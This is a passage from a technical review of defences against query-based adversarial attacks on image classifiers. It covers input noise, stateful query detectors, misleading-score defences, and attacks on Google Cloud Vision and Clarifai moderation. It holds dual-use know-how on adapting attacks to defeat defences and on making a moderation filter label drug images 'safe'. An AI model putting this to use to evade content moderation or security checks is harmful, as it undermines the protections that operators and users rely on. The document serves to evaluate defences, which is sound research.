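| Sign-OPT | 36.4%, 88.0% | 6.8%, 8.0% | 6.8%, 7.2% |

At 20,000 queries, noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Some of the remaining successes may be images that the noise alone occasionally moves across the decision boundary.

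With the defence in place, SimBA barely changed the image. After 20,000 queries, the perturbation had an average norm of 0.57, compared with 4.02 without the defence. If the step size was the usual 0.2, that is about eight accepted steps. The likely reason is that SimBA compares each new score with the last one it accepted. When noise dominates, it accepts a step only if the new score is the lowest so far, which we would expect to happen only nine or ten times in 20,000 random scores. This predicts a norm of about 0.57 after 5,000 queries and 0.62 after 20,000, close to the measured 0.52 and 0.57.

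Adding noise is effective against label-only attacks because they work near the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the label. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label for about a quarter of the queries in these attacks but for only 2.1% of unaltered images, so ordinary users barely notice the defence.

#### Does repeating queries work?

Byun and colleagues also tested a version of HopSkipJump for an attacker who knew about the noise. It sent each image several times and took the most common label. They ran it against the CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.01 and an L2 cap of 1. Without the defence, the attack had succeeded on 86.4% of images within 2,000 queries.

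| Times each image was sent | 50,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 200,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.0% | 30.1% | 31.0% |
| 5 | 29.3% | – | – |
| 10 | 27.3% | 34.9% | – |
| 20 | – | 34.0% | 46.6% |

Byun and colleagues conclude that a limited query budget restricts this attack. That is fair up to about 50,000 queries, where sending each image repeatedly did not help, but at 200,000 queries, sending each image 20 times raised the success rate by half. The noise meant that the attack needed at least a hundred times as many queries, but did not make it impossible.

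They also argue that averaging can't recover the true score, because a network's response to noise is not linear. In their example, the score is the squared length of the input, and noise of 0.01 on each of 150,528 values makes the average too high by about 15. But that error is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker compares two images' scores. In real networks the error generally varies between images, but the attacker is trying to fool the noisy classifier, which the average describes correctly.

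Noise protects less well against attacks whose trials change the score a lot. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tests the same pixel noise on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with 1,000 queries per image. Under an L2 cap of 1, the noise reduced Square Attack's success rate from 87.8% to 24.9%. Under an L∞ cap of 0.05, which allows an L2 norm of up to 2.8 on these images, the rate fell only from 99.4% to 80.5%. The noise is therefore much less useful to a defender who must also worry about visible changes.

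Surrogate models also weaken the noise defence, because they supply directions that the noise doesn't affect. Byun and colleagues found that noise alone could not stop an attack guided by surrogate gradients. Noise combined with adversarial training lowered that attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4% at 20,000 queries.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A stateful defence checks for the many nearly identical images that an attack sends. The operator stores a short description of each recent query, called its features, and measures the distance between each new query's features and the stored ones. If the distance is below a threshold, the operator rejects the query or suspends the account.

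A generous threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more innocent ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a limit on how well any such detector can do. They assume that distances between features roughly follow distances between images: the ratio of the two always lies between K_L and K_U. Let M be the average distance between two natural images and F the share of natural pairs that the detector wrongly flags. The attacker probes the classifier by adding Gaussian noise of spread β to an image. Then

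detection rate ≤ probability that a probe is shorter than (K_U/K_L)·M/(1 − F).

The proof has two steps:

1. If the threshold is t, the detector flags every pair of natural images closer than t/K_U. By Markov's inequality, these make up at least 1 − K_U·M/t of all pairs. A false-alarm rate of F therefore limits t to K_U·M/(1 − F).
2. The detector can flag a probe only if its length is at most t/K_L. Inserting the largest permitted t gives the bound.

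Probes get longer as β increases, so the bound falls. To keep catching more widely spread queries, the defender has to accept more false alarms.

The theorem is too weak to use for setting a threshold. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, probes with β = 0.01 are about 4.4 long. If the colour values of two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3, the photographs are about 133 apart. The bound then permits a detection rate of practically 100%, and it starts to limit that rate only when probes are longer than the distance between unrelated pictures. F also applies to a single pair of images, whereas a service compares each query with every image it has stored. With a million stored images and independent errors, a rate of one in a million per pair would flag about 63% of innocent queries.

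Hooda and colleagues also analyse a simpler detector that rounds each of the d values to a whole number and flags exact matches. Their bound is 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d·(1 − F), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d is the probability that every value moves by more than half a unit, although one such value is enough to escape a match. The bound is still valid, but for images with thousands of values it is almost exactly 1 at any realistic β.

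#### Tests on two detectors

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight, which groups pixel values into coarse bins and compares hashes of image segments, and PIHA, which compares patterns in a blurred version of the image's hues. They estimated false alarms using up to a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. To measure detection, they added noise of several strengths to 100 images and varied the threshold.

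Detecting more probes always meant more false alarms. At the same detection rate, probes with a larger spread produced more false alarms. PIHA detected more than Blacklight on the small images, but both did badly on ImageNet once β rose above 0.01.

Hooda and colleagues attribute PIHA's advantage to its larger ratio K_U/K_L, which raises the upper bound. But a higher upper bound doesn't make a detector better, so the ratio may explain little of the advantage. Test collections probably understate false alarms in practice, because real customers upload several frames of one scene or resend a photograph after cropping it.

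When a detector such as Blacklight works, it stops an attack after the first few flagged queries, however large the attacker's budget. According to Hooda and colleagues, Blacklight reduced some attacks' success rates to 0% in earlier tests. An attack's chances then depend on how many queries it can make before the operator reacts, so a plain query count is a poor predictor of success.

### Scores that mislead the search

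Two defences from 2026 keep the classifier's labels unchanged but alter its scores to mislead attackers who rely on them. This makes the smallest successful perturbation harder to find but doesn't change its size, because neither defence changes which images the classifier gets wrong.

#### Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, replace the true margin with a misleading one. They divide the range of margins into intervals of width 6 and each interval into narrow bands. In every other band, the reported margin rises with the true one. In the bands between, it is lower overall and falls as the true margin rises. With u as the distance from the bottom of the lowest interval, the two rules at their default settings are:

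- upper branch: reported margin = 1.8 + 0.7u;
- lower branch: reported margin = 1.8 − 0.3u.

Suppose the true margin is 2.9, which lies on the upper branch, so the attacker sees 3.83. A small step lowers the true margin to 2.8, which lies on the lower branch, so the attacker sees 0.96 and keeps the step. The next step lowers the true margin to 2.7, but the attacker sees 3.69 and rejects it. A true margin of 2.6 would show as 1.02, which also looks worse than 0.96. Within the interval, only images with a higher true margin now look better, so the search either stalls or raises the true margin.

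A large enough step could jump out of the interval, so the theoretical guarantee weakens as steps get larger. For a randomised version of the defence, Fu and colleagues prove that an attack that keeps only apparent improvements succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(w − c)/c⌋, even with unlimited queries. In this formula, w is the interval width, c is the most that one step can change the margin, and p is the chance of the upper branch. With w = 6 and p = ½, the limit is about 1 in 2,000 if c = 0.5, but 1 in 4 if c = 2. The proof also requires a starting margin of at least w, so it doesn't cover images that start close to the border.

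The experiments used Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ cap of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Fu and colleagues also tried three versions of the attack for attackers who expect a defence. One occasionally accepts an image that appears worse for the attack, another uses simulated annealing, doing so often at first and less later, and the third switches between lowering and raising the margin whenever it stalls. The success rates below are for a WideResNet-50 and include AAA, an earlier defence that bends the reported margin into a smooth wave.

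| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Pixel noise 0.01 | AAA | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.4% | 53.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Accepts some worse images | 63.6% | 47.2% | 44.2% | 35.2% |
| Simulated annealing | 41.9% | 43.3% | 44.1% | 39.1% |
| Reverses direction | 94.1% | 44.5% | 63.2% | 28.1% |

Fu and colleagues treat the 39.1% as the worst case for their defence. But simulated annealing succeeded on only 41.9% of images with no defence, so this row mainly reflects the attack's weakness. The attack was also weak on the other two networks, succeeding on 33.7% of images with the defence and 38.5% without it on one, and 18.6% and 22.0% on the other. The last row is better evidence, because reversing direction barely weakens the attack on an undefended network but seriously undermines AAA. However, Fu and colleagues designed that version to defeat AAA. An attack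 that is strong on an undefended network and also designed around the dashed lines might do better than any of these four.

The defence makes the scores that customers receive less reliable. It never changes the label, but the reported margin can be off by up to 6. A smaller interval distorts the scores less but also protects less, especially when the attacker is allowed larger perturbations.

#### Gradient confusion

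The other defence tries to point the attacker in the wrong direction. For each query, the operator computes how the true margin depends on the image, then looks for nearby probabilities that keep the same top label but whose margin would appear to depend on the image differently. The calculation adds about 15% to the time per query and, unlike Dashed Line Defense, requires access to the network's internals.

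The effect depends on θ, the angle between the true gradient and the gradient implied by the scores. For a very short step in a random direction, the probability that the scores wrongly indicate whether the step helps is θ/π. At 90°, the scores would be useless for choosing steps. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle during Square Attack was about 25 to 28°, which implies that the scores are wrong for roughly one step in seven.

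An error rate of one in seven shouldn't stop an attack. In the linear model, a tilt of 27° reduces the gain per step by 11%, and the attacker needs about 26% more queries for the same norm. Even at 50°, a typical angle on ImageNet, the factor is only 2.4. The measured effect on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 was much larger, with 1,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Norm cap | No defence | AAA | Gradient confusion |
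|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | L2, 1.0 | 82.7% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Bandits | L∞, 0.05 | 98.0% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack | L2, 1.0 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack | L∞, 0.05 | 99.4% | 43.4% | 30.7% |

Under the L∞ cap, Square Attack's successful runs averaged 11 queries with the defence and 112 without it. With the defence, most runs either succeeded almost at once or failed, so the search seems to get stuck rather than slow down. Perhaps the altered scores jump from one image to the next and create false minima, as the dashed lines are designed to do.

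*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also presents a theorem as proof that the defence slows attacks that estimate gradients. The theorem gives an upper limit on how steep the loss can still be after a number of steps. The defence raises that limit, but this does not rule out the attack being just as fast as before.

The defence was less impressive on ViT-B/16, the ImageNet transformer. It lowered Square Attack's success rate under the L∞ cap from 97.9% to 33.8%, whereas AAA lowered it to 26.7%. The total change in the probabilities also averaged 0.58, above the set limit of 0.5, probably because of adjustments made after the optimisation.

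Two versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16 were meant to represent adaptive attackers. The version that averaged ten answers had a success rate of 24.0%, and the one that reversed direction when stalled had 30.1%, both below the ordinary L∞ attack's 33.8%. Averaging can't help against a defence that returns the same answer every time, and the reversing attack came from a paper on a different defence. None of the tests used an attack designed around gradient confusion itself.

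#### What the label still gives away

Neither of these defences affects label-only attacks, so an attacker who distrusts the scores can ignore them and use one. The defences therefore can't raise the number of queries an attacker needs above what a label-only attack takes. On an undefended ResNet-50 with an L2 cap of 5, Byun and colleagues measured a success rate of 99.6% within 20,000 queries for HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. Misleading scores can thus raise the queries needed for an untargeted attack on such a network to about that number, but hardly beyond it. They can add more queries to a targeted attack, which is slowed far more by seeing only labels. To raise the number further, an operator also has to disturb the labels, as input noise does, or limit how many queries an attacker can make.

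### Tests on commercial services

Commercial services pose difficulties that laboratory networks don't. In 2019, Guo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which listed the concepts it found in an image and gave each a probability. Because the list was incomplete and had no single correct class, they used SimBA to remove the original top three concepts by lowering the highest of their probabilities. It succeeded on about 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls. In one example, "Weapon" and "Gun" replaced labels for camera equipment, although the service had already given "Gun" a probability of 61% for the original image.

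The competing attack, the low-frequency Boundary Attack (LFBA), had a 25% success rate within the same number of calls. LFBA used only labels, while SimBA used the probabilities. LFBA's norm limit was the largest norm in any successful SimBA run, so it depended on the images chosen.

Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images at the time, so 5,000 calls cost $7.50. Guo and colleagues left out the other rival attacks because they might have cost up to $150 per image, the price of 100,000 calls. At the same rate, the input noise tested on CIFAR-10 would have raised the attacker's bill from $3 per image for an 86.4% success rate to $300 for 46.6%.

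An earlier test shows that an attack can need few queries when large perturbations are allowed. In *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) attacked two Clarifai services that flag indecent images and other content needing moderation. They estimated gradients for groups of pixels at a time and needed about 200 queries and one minute per image. In their printed example, the label changed from "drug" with a confidence of 0.99 to "safe" with 0.96, while the drugs remained clearly visible. The L∞ cap was 32 levels out of 255, or about 0.125, two and a half times the usual 0.05. The 200 queries aren't comparable with the 5,000 on Google's service, because Clarifai's services had so few categories and the cap was so loose.

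#### What a small sample can't settle

With 50 images, a success rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. Fifty images are enough to separate SimBA from LFBA, but not to rank two attacks of similar strength. Telling 70% from 60% reliably would take about 350 images per attack, or up to $2,600 in calls at the 2019 price.

Testing more images would not make attacks on commercial services easier to repeat or interpret. An operator can replace the model, round the scores differently or start comparing queries without telling anyone, so a later researcher may be unable to repeat the test. Two attacks run a week apart may have faced different systems. When an attack fails, it is also hard to tell from outside the service whether the cause was a hidden defence or a difficult image.

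The tests show that Google's service was vulnerable in 2019 and Clarifai's in 2017. They don't show how vulnerable either service is now or what an attack would require. Neither test varied the step size and recorded both the number of queries and the final norm, so neither measured the trade-off between the two on a commercial service.
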